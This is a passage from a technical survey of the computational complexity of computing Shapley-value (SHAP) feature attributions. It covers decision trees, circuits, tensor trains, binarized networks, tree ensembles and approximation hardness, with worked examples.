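Interpolation recovered the same totals, 3/4, 2 and 1, earlier from three oracle queries. The score is 1/2 · (1/3 · 3/4 + 1/6 · 2 + 1/3 · 1) = 11/24. For feature 2, the circuit reduces to x1 when x2 = 1 and to x1 AND x3 when x2 = 0. The lists are (1/2, 3/2, 1) and (1/4, 1, 1), respectively, and the score is 1/2 · (1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/2) = 1/12.

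A convolution takes at most about n² multiplications, so a circuit with C connections needs on the order of C · n² arithmetic operations per score. With 100 features and 10,000 connections, that is about 10^8 operations, whereas applying the definition directly means averaging 2^99 marginal contributions. For features with more than two values, the only change is that a gate tests whether a feature has some value v, and its list becomes the probability of v followed by 1 if the explained input has that value and 0 otherwise.

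### Decision trees and the two conditions

A decision tree is a circuit of this kind. A split on x_j translates into (x_j AND right subtree) OR (NOT x_j AND left subtree). The two inputs of the OR require opposite values of x_j, so they cannot both be true. The ANDs are decomposable as long as no path tests the same feature twice. The translation takes linear time, so if the features are independent, the exact scores of a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time. The same holds for binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may merge, provided no path repeats a feature. The theorem also covers some deterministic and decomposable circuits that are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree or diagram of this sort.

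Both conditions are necessary for the rules to work. If we apply the OR rule directly to x2 OR x3, each input has the extended list (1/2, 3/2, 1), and their sum is (1, 3, 2) instead of the correct (3/4, 2, 1), because it double-counts the cases where both features are 1. The AND rule fails on (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3). Each half is true with probability 3/4, but both halves depend on x1, so the probability that both are true is 5/8 rather than the product 9/16.

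Better rules would not help, because Arenas and colleagues prove that the scores are #P-hard to compute if either determinism or decomposability is dropped. By De Morgan's laws, A AND B is the same as NOT (NOT A OR NOT B), so we can rewrite any circuit in linear time without AND gates. The new circuit is decomposable because decomposability restricts only AND gates. A fast algorithm for decomposable circuits would therefore work for all circuits, for which even model counting is #P-hard. Removing the OR gates instead gives a deterministic circuit, and the same argument applies. DNF formulas are a less artificial example. Their ANDs join distinct features, so they are decomposable, but their terms can overlap, so they may not be deterministic.

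The algorithm can also be used for some other classifiers if they are first compiled into a suitable circuit. Arenas and colleagues note that Bertossi and Leon did this for binary neural networks in 2023. Compilation cannot be fast for every classifier, because model counting would then be easy for all of them.

### When features are dependent

Real features are rarely independent. For example, income and repayment history tend to be correlated. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, by Marzouk and colleagues, shows for which combinations of model, SHAP variant and feature distribution the scores remain easy to compute.

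Hidden Markov models are the most general distributions on their map. Such a model generates the features one after another while a hidden state changes at random, and each feature depends only on the state at its own step. Independent features need just one state. The rows of a dataset also fit this form if the hidden state is a row number, chosen at the start and then fixed. The naive Bayes distribution fits too, with the parent feature as the hidden state.

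| Model | SHAP variant | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, summed trees, linear regression | interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, summed trees, linear regression | conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Majority-vote trees | interventional and conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
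| Sigmoid neural network | interventional | NP-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |

Baseline SHAP needs no distribution. Its scores can be computed in polynomial time for the models in the first row, but computing them is hard for the voting trees and both kinds of network. The hardness entries are lower bounds, so a problem marked "NP-hard" may also be #P-hard. In the conditional row, for instance, the proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues for models that return one feature also shows #P-hardness for datasets, since a tree with a single split is such a model.

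For trees and linear regression, moving from independent to dependent features makes conditional scores hard to compute but leaves interventional scores easy. The definitions suggest that the difference comes from a divisor in conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP gives each random input z the same probability for every coalition S, whereas conditional SHAP also divides by P(z_S = x_S), the probability that a random input agrees with x on S. This divisor changes with S, so the Shapley sum contains exponentially many fractions with different denominators. The hardness proofs for naive Bayes and for datasets both use these differing denominators.

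Without the division, the scores for a single tree can be computed quickly. Take a reference input z and a leaf with value c. Along the path to the leaf, suppose that x passes and z fails the tests on a features, that z passes and x fails the tests on b features, and that both pass the rest. The mixed input (x_S; z_rest) reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all of the a features and none of the b features. If the features are added to S in random order, each of the a features completes this condition when it comes after the other a − 1 and before all b, so the leaf adds c · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)! to its score. Each of the b features breaks the condition when it comes after all a and before the other b − 1, so the leaf subtracts c · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)! from its score. Summing these contributions over the leaves gives the baseline scores.

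For example, suppose a tree for the running example splits on x1, then x2, then x3, and the reference is (0, 0, 0). The accepting leaf with x1 = x2 = 1 adds 1/2 to the scores of features 1 and 2. The accepting leaf with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 adds 1/6 to the scores of features 1 and 3 and subtracts 1/3 from the score of feature 2. The totals for features 1, 2 and 3 are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as before. Averaging the baseline scores over the rows of a dataset, with each row used as the reference, gives the interventional scores for that dataset.

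A hidden Markov model can generate exponentially many reference inputs, so this method no longer works for it. Marzouk and colleagues instead use weighted automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and multiply a vector by a matrix for each symbol. They translate trees, sums of trees and linear models into such automata and prove that interventional and baseline scores then take polynomial time to compute. TreeSHAP is limited to empirical distributions, and LinearSHAP, the standard tool for linear models, assumes independence, so the theorem extends exact computation to more distributions for both kinds of model.

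The polynomial-time results also cover global scores, which average a feature's score over all inputs from the distribution. For interventional SHAP, the feature scores for an input x sum to f(x) minus the average output (the efficiency property), so the global scores sum to zero across features. In a linear model, every global score is zero. This limits the usefulness of computing these particular global scores quickly.

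### Summed trees and voting trees

Many tree ensembles used for regression output a weighted sum of their trees, f = w_1·T_1 + … + w_m·T_m. Expectations are linear, so the value of every coalition is the same weighted sum of the values for the single trees. By the linearity condition, so are the scores:

φ_i(f) = w_1·φ_i(T_1) + … + w_m·φ_i(T_m)

For all three variants, scoring 500 trees takes about 500 times as long as scoring one whenever a single tree's scores can be computed quickly.

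An ensemble that classifies by majority vote compares the sum of the votes with a threshold and outputs only 0 or 1. The scores of the single trees then no longer determine the scores of the ensemble. For example, if one tree computes x1, a second computes x2 OR x3, and a third always outputs 0, a majority requires both of the first two trees to vote 1. The ensemble therefore computes the running example, with scores 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. If the third tree instead always outputs 1, the ensemble computes x1 OR x2 OR x3, and each feature scores 1/24. The scores of the single trees are the same in both cases, because a constant tree gives every feature a score of zero.

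The same device gives a hardness proof. The NP-complete problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of zeros and ones to n variables satisfies m clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. Marzouk and colleagues add a feature x_(n+1) and build one small tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause holds and x_(n+1) = 1. They also add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all m clauses hold and x_(n+1) = 1.

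Let the explained input be all ones and the reference all zeros. Each coalition of the original features then corresponds to the assignment that sets its members to one and the rest to zero. When x_(n+1) joins, the output rises from 0 to 1 if that assignment satisfies the formula and stays at 0 otherwise. The marginal contributions are never negative, so the score of x_(n+1) is positive exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. Even deciding whether this baseline score is positive is therefore NP-hard, although each tree reads only four features.

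A similar argument works for neural networks. Deciding whether a given player in a weighted voting game is a dummy, meaning that the player's vote never changes the outcome, is coNP-complete. Marzouk and colleagues build networks that simulate these games, so that one can tell from a feature's baseline score whether the corresponding player is a dummy.

Many tree-ensemble classifiers compute a total score or an average probability before they apply the threshold. This quantity is a sum of trees, so its SHAP scores are easy to compute. However, these scores explain what raised or lowered that quantity, which may differ from what determined the predicted class.

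### Tensor trains

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues extend exact interventional SHAP to a broader class of models and show that many processors working in parallel can compute it very quickly. A tensor is an array with any number of indices. A model with n features, each taking N values, is a tensor with n indices and N^n entries, one output for each input. A tensor train stores such an array as a chain of n small pieces called cores. The core for feature j contains one matrix G_j(x_j) for each value of that feature, and the model's output is the product

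f(x) = G_1(x_1) · G_2(x_2) · … · G_n(x_n)

where the first matrix has one row and, for a model with a single output, the last has one column. If no matrix is larger than d × d, the train stores at most n · N · d² numbers. The size d is the rank of the train.

The running example has a train of rank 2:

- G_1(x1) is the single number x1.
- G_2(x2) is the row (1 − x2, x2).
- G_3(x3) is the column with entries x3 and 1.

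The product is x1 · [ (1 − x2) · x3 + x2 ], which is again the deterministic form of the circuit. The middle row records whether x2 has already satisfied the OR.

A probability distribution can also be written as a tensor train. For independent features, each matrix is a single number, the probability of that feature's value. For a hidden Markov model, the rank is the number of hidden states.

We can compute the Shapley weights with only a counter. To score feature i, we represent a coalition by setting a switch s_j to 1 or 0 for each feature j. The matrix for any other feature adds one to the counter if that feature's switch is on. The matrix for feature i multiplies by +1 if its switch is on and by −1 if it is off, which produces the difference in the marginal contribution. At the end of the chain, the counter holds the number k of other features in the coalition, and we multiply by k!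 · (n − k − 1)! / n!. Marzouk and colleagues also carry the label i along the chain, which raises the rank of the weights from about n to n² but lets one chain give the scores of all features.

A small array for each feature, which the paper describes as a router, connects the three trains. If switch s_j is on, the router passes the explained value x_j to the model, and otherwise it passes the random value z_j. Once we fix all the switches and random values, each feature has one matrix from each train. We can combine the three into a larger matrix B_j(s_j, z_j), and the whole score is a sum of products of these matrices. Each factor depends on only one switch and one random value, so

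Σ over all s and z of B_1(s_1, z_1) · … · B_n(s_n, z_n) = [ Σ B_1(s_1, z_1) ] · … · [ Σ B_n(s_n, z_n) ]

where each bracket on the right sums over the switch and random value of one feature only. The left side has 2^n · N^n terms, but the right side is a product of just n matrices, each a sum of 2N terms.

To see this for feature 1 of the running example, let a power of t record the counter. Feature 1 contributes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For feature 2, switching off gives the average row (1/2, 1/2) and switching on gives t · (0, 1), so the sum is (1/2, 1/2 + t). For feature 3, the sum is the column with entries 1/2 + t and 1 + t. Multiplying the row by the column gives

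1/2 · (1/2 + t) + (1/2 + t) · (1 + t) = 3/4 + 2t + t²

The coefficients 3/4, 2 and 1 are the size totals from the circuit algorithm, so the score is again 11/24.

### Why the chain suits parallel computers

Matrix multiplication is associative, so we don't have to work through the chain from left to right. We can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then multiply neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on. With 1,024 features, this takes 10 rounds in place of 1,023 successive multiplications. Each multiplication is itself fast in parallel, because every entry of the result is a sum of products and we can add the terms of a sum in pairs too. If the model has rank d_M and the distribution has rank d_P, the total time grows as

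log n · (log n + log d_M + log d_P)

This places the problem in NC², the level of NC where parallel running time grows as the square of the logarithm of the input size. Marzouk and colleagues calculate that the method needs on the order of n^5 · d_M · d_P processors. That is polynomial, but n^5 alone is 10^10 for 100 features. The paper reports no experiments, so the speedup on a real graphics processor is unknown.

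The theorem applies to every model that can be converted quickly into a tensor train, including decision trees, sums of decision trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks. To convert a tree, give each leaf one state that stays active as long as the features read so far agree with the path to that leaf. The rank is then at most the number of leaves, whatever order the train reads the features in. A linear model needs rank 2, for a running total and a constant 1.

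Sums and votes also differ for tensor trains. Placing the matrices of two trains as blocks in a larger matrix adds the two functions and their ranks. Multiplying two functions, which for outputs of 0 and 1 means taking their AND, multiplies their ranks. A sum of 30 trains of rank 2 therefore has rank at most 60, but computing their AND by multiplication gives a train of rank 2^30, or about a billion.

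We can avoid that growth by leaving the 30 chains separate and connecting them in a grid. This gives a general tensor network, in which the cores may form any graph. Such a network is compact and easy to build, even for an AND of many clauses, but Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores for general tensor networks is #P-hard. Their fast algorithm applies only if the model fits into a single chain of manageable rank. They show that this is possible for some binarized neural networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or +1.

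## Which measures of model size drive the cost

Converting a binarized neural network into a tensor train is fast for some networks and infeasible for others. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues determine which measure of network size explains the difference. Candidates include depth, the number of layers, and width W, the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer.

A third candidate is R, the largest threshold of any neuron in the network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs, which are −1 or +1, by weights of −1 or +1, and outputs +1 if the sum is above a cutoff. Equivalently, it outputs +1 when at least a certain number of its inputs have the same sign as their weights, and that number is its threshold. A neuron with few inputs cannot need a large threshold, so Marzouk and colleagues treat R as a measure of sparsity.

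| What stays small | Exact interventional SHAP for binarized networks |
|---|---|
| Depth | para-NP-hard |
| Width | in XP |
| Width and R | FPT |

These results hold for independent features, for the rows of a dataset and for any distribution given as a tensor train.

### Why shallow networks are still hard

Computing SHAP scores is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a problem known to be #P-hard, which is counting the satisfying assignments of a formula that is an AND of m clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The network has one hidden neuron per clause, connected to that clause's three variables and given a threshold of 1, so that it fires when the clause holds. An output neuron with threshold m fires only when every clause holds. The network therefore accepts exactly the satisfying assignments, and the counting identity gives their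 number from the SHAP scores.

This network has one hidden neuron per clause of the formula, so it can be very wide. Small thresholds do not help as long as the width is unlimited. If we change the output neuron so that it fires when at least one clause neuron is off, every threshold is 1. The network then accepts the assignments that violate the formula, which are just as hard to count.

### Why narrow networks are easier

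A counter can simulate a single neuron. It reads the features from left to right, adds one whenever a feature agrees with the neuron, and stops counting at the threshold. For W neurons in the first hidden layer, W counters run in parallel, and their joint state after the last feature shows which neurons fire.

The layers after the first hidden layer depend on the input only through those W on-or-off values. There are 2^W possible patterns of these values, and running the remaining layers once on each pattern gives a table of outputs. Extra depth adds little to the running time because it only makes each of these runs longer.

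The running example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), needs two hidden neurons, both with threshold 1. The first takes x1 as input, and the second takes x2 and x3. On the input (1, 0, 1), the counters start at (0, 0), move to (1, 0) after x1, stay there after x2, and reach (1, 1) after x3. Both neurons fire, and the table gives the output 1.

To turn this into a tensor train, we let each core's matrices record how a feature moves the counters from one joint state to another. The rank is the number of joint states, and the tensor-train algorithm then computes the scores in time polynomial in the rank. Marzouk and colleagues give the cost of the conversion as R^W times a polynomial in the depth, the number of features and the number of values per feature. (A counter that runs from 0 to R has R + 1 states, which changes the base slightly but not the classification.)

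Both positive results follow from this cost. A threshold in the first hidden layer is at most the number of features n, so if only the width W is bounded, the cost is at most about n^W. The exponent grows with W, which puts the problem in XP. If both W and R are parameters, R^W is a function of the parameters alone and multiplies a fixed polynomial, so the problem is in FPT.

With R = 3, the factor is 3^10 = 59,049 at width 10 and 3^100, or about 5 · 10^47, at width 100. With 100 features and no limit on R, the factor could be 100^10 = 10^20 at width 10.

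In the version with the table, only the first hidden layer contributes to the exponent. Later layers can be wide because the construction only runs them forwards. A network whose first hidden layer has ten binary neurons with small thresholds is therefore tractable, even if its later layers are wider.

Ordinary training does not produce small thresholds. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 black-and-white image and has no bias fires when more than half of the pixels match its weights. Its threshold is therefore 393, and ten such neurons give a factor of about 10^26. Getting a small R requires training for it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard did this for a different purpose and found that networks with constrained thresholds are easier to verify formally.

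The theorem also depends on the binary weights. For real-valued networks, the problem is already hard for a single sigmoid neuron, so bounding width and depth does not help. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every input gives a different running total, and a counter would need 2^n states. Weights of a few digits keep the number of totals manageable, so the same construction should work with larger counters, but Marzouk and colleagues prove their result only for weights of −1 and +1. It does not give a fast exact method for narrow standard networks.

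### Many small trees or a few large ones

The size of an ensemble that classifies by vote can be measured by the number of base models or by the size of the largest one. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) treat each measure as a parameter. They assume independent features, so the interventional and conditional variants of Shapley values coincide.

| Base models | Size of each is bounded | Number k is bounded |
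|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | para-#P-hard | #W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Linear classifiers | para-#P-hard | para-#P-hard, from k = 1 |
| Neural networks | para-#P-hard | para-#P-hard, from k = 1 |

Here #W[1] is the counting version of W[1], so a #W[1]-hard problem is unlikely to have an FPT algorithm.

Making the base models smaller does not remove the hardness. The earlier hardness proof for voting trees used only one small tree per clause, plus trees that always vote 0. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard even when every clause has the form x_i OR x_j, so three leaves per tree are enough for hardness.

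Limiting the number of trees does help. Suppose there are k trees with at most m leaves each. For any choice of one leaf from every tree, the k paths to those leaves either include two that contradict each other, in which case no input reaches all the chosen leaves, or fix some of the features and leave the rest free. In the second case, the inputs that satisfy the tests on the paths form a box, and each tree's vote is the same throughout the box. There are at most m^k boxes, and they do not overlap, because two different choices differ in at least one tree and an input reaches only one leaf of that tree.

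With independent features, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of the values it fixes. The expected output is the total probability of the boxes that the ensemble accepts. Interpolation then turns expected outputs into SHAP scores. The method also works for weighted votes, since it only has to check whether the total weight in favour reaches the threshold.

The running example appeared earlier as a vote among three trees, one for x1, one for x2 OR x3 and one that always outputs 0. They have two, three and one leaves, which gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 boxes. The ensemble outputs 1 on two of them, x1 = x2 = 1 with probability 1/4 and x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 with probability 1/8. These probabilities add up to the average output, 3/8.

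Five trees with 32 leaves give at most 32^5 boxes, about 33.6 million, which a computer can go through. A hundred such trees give 32^100, or about 3 · 10^150. If we hold the total number of leaves at 160, the bound changes enormously with how they are divided up:

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Boxes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.4 · 10^7 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 · 10^12 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.2 · 10^24 |

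Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who care about explanations to use fewer, deeper trees. In practice, though, random forests often have a hundred trees or more, and boosting usually combines many shallow ones, which puts these models among the cases in the table that need the most computation. For such models, explaining the summed score before the threshold takes far less computation.

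The boxes are also the leaves of one large tree. This tree starts as the first tree, with a copy of the second attached to every leaf, a copy of the third attached to every leaf of the result, and so on. It has at most m^k final leaves, each of which outputs the majority vote. Exact interventional scores for a single tree can be computed in polynomial time even when the features follow a hidden Markov model, so the XP bound for independent features also holds for those distributions.

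### Why the number of trees stays in the exponent

If the number of leaves per tree is a constant, m^k depends only on k and the problem is in FPT. Without that limit, an FPT algorithm is unlikely, because it could be used to count cliques.

An ensemble of decision trees that decides by majority vote can encode the cliques in a graph that contain one vertex of each colour. Suppose the graph has k colours and m vertices of each colour. Each vertex gets a binary number of log m bits within its colour, so an input with k · log m binary features picks one vertex per colour. For each pair of colours, one tree reads the bits for both and votes 1 if the two chosen vertices are neighbours. The ensemble also includes enough trees that always vote 0 for a majority to require a 1 from every other tree. It therefore accepts an input exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique, so the number of accepted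 inputs is the number of these cliques.

With four colours and 16 vertices of each, there are 16 features and six trees of 256 leaves, plus the constant trees. The number of trees grows roughly as the square of the number of colours, k, and does not depend on the number of vertices. An algorithm whose running-time exponent did not grow with the number of trees would therefore count cliques with an exponent that did not grow with k. When the features are fair coin flips, computing SHAP for voting trees is exactly as hard as counting cliques, which makes it #W[1]-complete with the number of trees as the parameter.

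### Linear classifiers and the length of their weights

For ensembles of linear classifiers, bounding the number of base models does not make exact SHAP scores tractable, because they are hard to compute even for a single classifier. Such a classifier outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its features reaches a cutoff. Suppose the weights are the whole numbers from a partition problem. Exact SHAP scores would give the number of accepted inputs with cutoff c and the number with cutoff c + 1, and the difference is the number of subsets that sum to exactly c. For the weights 1, 2 and 3, five subsets sum to at least 3 and three sum to at least 4, so two sum to exactly 3.

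As with logistic regression, the hardness for a single linear classifier depends on its weights having many digits. Bassan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the weights are small whole numbers. The problem is still #P-hard for an ensemble of such classifiers when the number of classifiers is unlimited.

That seems to leave open the case of an ensemble of a few linear classifiers with small weights, but the result on binarized networks covers an important part of it. A majority vote is a threshold neuron, so if k linear classifiers have weights of −1 and +1, their vote is a binarized network with one hidden layer of width k, and exact SHAP is in XP. The number of linear classifiers can therefore be a useful parameter when their weights are small, although the table above, read alone, suggests that it never is.

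### How many features interact at once

Some models are sums of terms that each depend on only a few features. The largest number of features in any term is the model's interaction order, k. By linearity, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate terms. Under interventional SHAP, a term's calculation can leave out features that do not appear in the term, so each term requires only 2^k coalition values. When the features are independent and binary, one can compute these values from a table of the term's 2^k outputs by averaging over one feature at a time.

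The running example can be written as x1·x2 + x1·x3 − x1·x2·x3. At the input (1, 1, 1) with fair coins, each of the first two products rises from an average of 1/4 to 1, and by symmetry its two features get 3/8 each. The third product rises from an average of 1/8 to 1, and because it is subtracted, each of its three features gets −7/24. Feature 1 therefore scores 3/8 + 3/8 − 7/24 = 11/24, and feature 2 scores 3/8 − 7/24 = 1/12, as before.

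A model with 100 features and a term for every pair has 4,950 terms and needs 19,800 coalition values, compared with 2^100 in the definition. A sum of trees of depth 6 can also be written as terms that each involve few features, since the path to each leaf tests at most six. However, the terms have to be known, and for a black-box model this would first require finding which of the roughly n^k possible groups of features interact.

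Scores can be hard to compute even when the interaction order is 1. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models of the form β0 + β1·f1(x1) + … + βn·fn(xn), where each component reads a single feature. If the features are independent and each takes a constant number of values, computing exact scores for the numerical output takes polynomial time. If a threshold turns the sum into a class, computing the scores is #P-complete, because the model can then be a linear classifier. As with a single linear classifier, the problem becomes manageable when the coefficients are small whole numbers.

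The kind of component matters when features can take very many values. A 32-bit feature has over four billion possible values, and the values of a continuous feature cannot be listed. If the components are splines, which are made of polynomial pieces, their averages have simple formulas and the scores for the numerical output are still easy to compute. If the components are neural networks or boosted trees, computing exact scores is #P-complete, even though each component takes only one number as input. The bound of 2^k per term therefore assumes that the term's coalition values are easy to compute.

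It also assumes that absent features have no effect, which is false for conditional SHAP when features are dependent. For example, the model that returns the parent feature of a naive Bayes distribution has interaction order 1, but its conditional SHAP scores are NP-hard to compute.

### How the features of a formula are connected

For a classifier given as an AND of clauses, the number of features per clause is a poor guide to running time, since counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard even with two features per clause. How the clauses connect the features matters more. These connections form a graph with a vertex for each feature and an edge between any two features that share a clause. The treewidth w of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a square grid has treewidth equal to its side length, and a graph with edges between all pairs of its n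 vertices has treewidth n − 1.

A graph of treewidth w can be covered by overlapping groups of at most w + 1 features, arranged in a tree. Every clause fits inside some group, and the groups that contain any given feature are connected in the tree. A standard method uses this tree to compile the formula into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, for which exact scores are easy to compute when the features are independent.

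The construction starts at one group and creates a branch for every setting of its features that violates no clause inside the group. Two different settings cannot both hold, so the OR gate that joins the branches is deterministic. Once a setting is fixed, the parts of the formula reached through different neighbouring groups share no free features, so the AND gate that joins them is decomposable. The construction then repeats these steps for each neighbouring group. The circuit below a group depends only on the values of the features that it shares with the group above, so many branches can share one copy. In total, there are at most 2^(w+1) branches per group. Finding a suitable arrangement is also FPT in w, so computing the scores is FPT in w too.

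The graph of the formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND … AND (x99 OR x100) is a path, so its treewidth w is 1, and 99 groups of two features need at most 396 branches. If the same kind of clause connects 10,000 features in a 100 × 100 grid, the treewidth is 100 and the bound for a single group is 2^101 branches.

A large value of one parameter, such as treewidth, also does not show that a model is hard, because another parameter may be small. For example, a neuron that fires when more than half of its n inputs are on has treewidth n − 1 when written directly as clauses, because the clauses join every pair of features. But a counter with about n/2 states is enough to compute its scores.

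### Coalitions that have the same value

The final parameter concerns the coalitions instead of the model. In causal Shapley values, also known as do-Shapley values, v(S) comes from a structural causal model, which is a directed acyclic graph with an equation that computes each variable from its parents and random noise. To find v(S), we set the features in S to their values in x, compute the other variables from their equations, and take the expected outcome. Unlike in interventional SHAP, setting one feature also changes the features downstream of it.

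Suppose family income affects tutoring, tutoring affects a test score, and only the test score affects university admission. Once we force the test score, income and tutoring can no longer influence admission. Once we force tutoring, income can no longer influence it either. The eight coalitions therefore have only four distinct values.

| Coalitions | Value |
|---|---|
| none | v_0 |
| {income} | v_1 |
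| {tutoring}, {income, tutoring} | v_2 |
| the four that contain the test score | v_3 |

Income changes the value only if it joins first, which happens in a third of all orders, so its score is (v_1 − v_0)/3.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into an exact algorithm. Each class of equivalent coalitions consists of a smallest set, a largest set and every set in between. A short formula gives the total Shapley weight of a class from the sizes of its smallest and largest sets and whether the feature belongs to them, so the algorithm doesn't need to list the members.

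The algorithm finds the classes by starting from the set of all features, which is the largest member of its class. It then removes one feature at a time, choosing only features that also belong to the smallest member of the current class. Each removal produces the largest member of another class, and this process provably reaches every class. With d features, e edges in the graph and r classes, the running time is proportional to r · (d + e + T), where T is the time needed to compute one coalition value.

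The number of classes, r, is about d when the d features form a chain, as in the admission example, and 2^d when every feature affects the outcome only directly. With 20 features, these cases require about 20 and about a million evaluations. On causal graphs learned from real datasets, Witter and colleagues find that r typically lies between these extremes. Because r is unknown before the algorithm runs, they also provide an estimator that uses a fixed number of evaluations. Each evaluation covers a new class, and the estimate becomes exact once all r classes are covered.

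If the causal graph includes hidden common causes, the available data may not determine every coalition value. Checking whether the data determine each one would be another exponential task, but Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the d coalitions that contain only one feature.

A small r limits the number of coalition values but not the time T needed to compute each one, which the algorithm takes as given. If the outcome equation is a logistic regression with many random inputs, computing a single expected outcome exactly can be #P-hard even when the graph has very few classes.

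## When a percentage-error guarantee is impossible

If no suitable parameter is small, computing exact scores may be infeasible, and the natural fallback is to approximate them. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error of 50 per cent, or even 99 per cent, for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas. This holds even though model counting for DNF formulas, which is #P-hard, has an FPRAS.

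### Counting by sampling

Trying random inputs and recording the fraction accepted can estimate how many inputs a formula accepts, but it fails when that fraction is tiny. An AND of 100 features accepts one input in 2^100, so any realistic number of trials would give an estimate of zero.

The method of Karp and colleagues samples only inputs that the formula accepts. Each AND in the formula is called a term, and a term with j of the n features accepts 2^(n−j) inputs. The sum of these numbers over all terms, U, counts an input once for every term it satisfies. To correct for the repeats, the method picks a term with probability proportional to its number of inputs, then picks a random input that satisfies it. It records a hit if no earlier term accepts the same input. Every accepted input has exactly one first term that accepts it, so the expected fraction of hits is the true count divided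 by U.

The running example has the terms x1 AND x2 and x1 AND x3. Each accepts two inputs, so U = 4. Three of the four pairs of a term and an input it accepts are hits, because (1, 1, 1) is accepted by both terms but counts only with the first. The estimate therefore converges to 4 · 3/4 = 3, the correct count.

With m terms, an input satisfies at most m of them, so the hit rate is at least 1/m. Estimating such a rate to within a relative error of ε takes on the order of m/ε² samples, which is polynomial.

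An estimate of how many inputs a DNF formula accepts, even with a percentage-error guarantee, does not help with counting the inputs it rejects. If a formula over 100 features rejects a single input, an estimate of the accepted inputs that is correct to within 1 per cent is too coarse to show whether the formula rejects any, and a SHAP score can depend on whether it does.

### A score that is zero only if the formula is always true

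Arenas and colleagues take any DNF formula F and add a new feature x to get F OR x, which is also a DNF formula. The features are fair coin flips, and the input being explained has x = 1. Adding x to a coalition S guarantees that the output is 1, so x's marginal contribution is 1 − v(S), the probability that F OR x outputs 0 when only S is fixed. If F outputs 1 on every input, all these contributions are zero, and so is the score of x. If F outputs 0 on some input, x's contribution to the empty coalition is positive and none of its other contributions is negative, so its score is positive.

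An algorithm with a relative guarantee can tell these cases apart, because it must return 0 when the true score is 0 and at least (1 − ε) · s, which is positive, when the true score is s > 0. One run on x therefore determines, with probability at least 3/4, whether F accepts every input. That problem is coNP-complete for DNF formulas, so a polynomial-time algorithm would place NP inside BPP, which implies NP = RP.

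The argument works for every fixed ε below 1 but fails at ε = 1, because an algorithm that always returns 0 then meets the guarantee.

The scores involved can be extremely small. Suppose F has 30 features and rejects only the all-zeros input, so that there are 31 features in all, and let the explained input be all ones. Fixing any feature of F to 1 makes F true, so x contributes only if it joins first. That happens in 1/31 of all orders, and the contribution is then 2^(−31), the probability that all 31 coins come up 0. The score is

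1 / (31 · 2^31) ≈ 1.5 · 10^(−11)

The score depends on where the rejected input lies. If F instead rejects only the input where its 30 features are all 1, fixing k of them leaves a rejection probability of 2^(−(31−k)). Every k from 0 to 30 is equally likely when x joins, so the score is (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−31))/31, or about 0.032. That is two billion times larger, and ordinary sampling would detect it easily. The zero test is hard because nobody knows in advance where a rejected input might be, or whether there is one.

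### Two features per term

The previous proof does not apply to monotone formulas, which contain no negations. A nontrivial monotone formula F rejects the all-zeros input, so the score of x in F OR x is never zero. Arenas and colleagues nevertheless prove the same impossibility for monotone DNF formulas with at most two features per term.

Their proof turns a graph into a formula. Each vertex becomes a feature, and each pair of vertices without an edge becomes a term. An input switches on a set of vertices, and the formula rejects it exactly when no two of them lack an edge, which means that they form a clique. The empty set and single vertices also count as cliques. With n vertices and an all-ones input, the score of x is therefore a weighted count of cliques:

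φ_x = 1/(2(n + 1)) · Σ over k of [ 1/C(n, k) ] · 2^(−(n−k)) · (cliques containing S, summed over all S of size k)

For example, take four vertices a, b, c and d with a single edge between a and b. The formula has five terms and rejects six inputs, one for each clique: the empty set, the four single vertices and {a, b}. The score of x is 1/10 · (6/16 + 6/32 + 1/24) = 29/480, or about 0.06.

Deciding whether a graph has a clique of m vertices is NP-hard, but a rough estimate of the score would not show whether the largest clique has m vertices or m − 1. The proof therefore uses a gap version of the problem, in which the graph either has a clique of m vertices or has no clique of more than m/3, and an algorithm must decide which. The PCP theorem, which is about proofs that can be checked by reading a few randomly chosen bits, implies that this version is still NP-hard.

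Many small cliques can still outweigh one large clique in the count. To fix this, we replace each vertex with r copies, joined to one another and to all copies of the original vertex's neighbours. Each clique of s vertices then produces (2^r − 1)^s cliques, because any non-empty set of copies can stand in for each vertex. In the four-vertex example, the largest clique soon dominates the count as r grows.

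| Copies per vertex | From the empty set | From single vertices | From {a, b} | Share from {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 4,092 | 1,046,529 | 99.6% |

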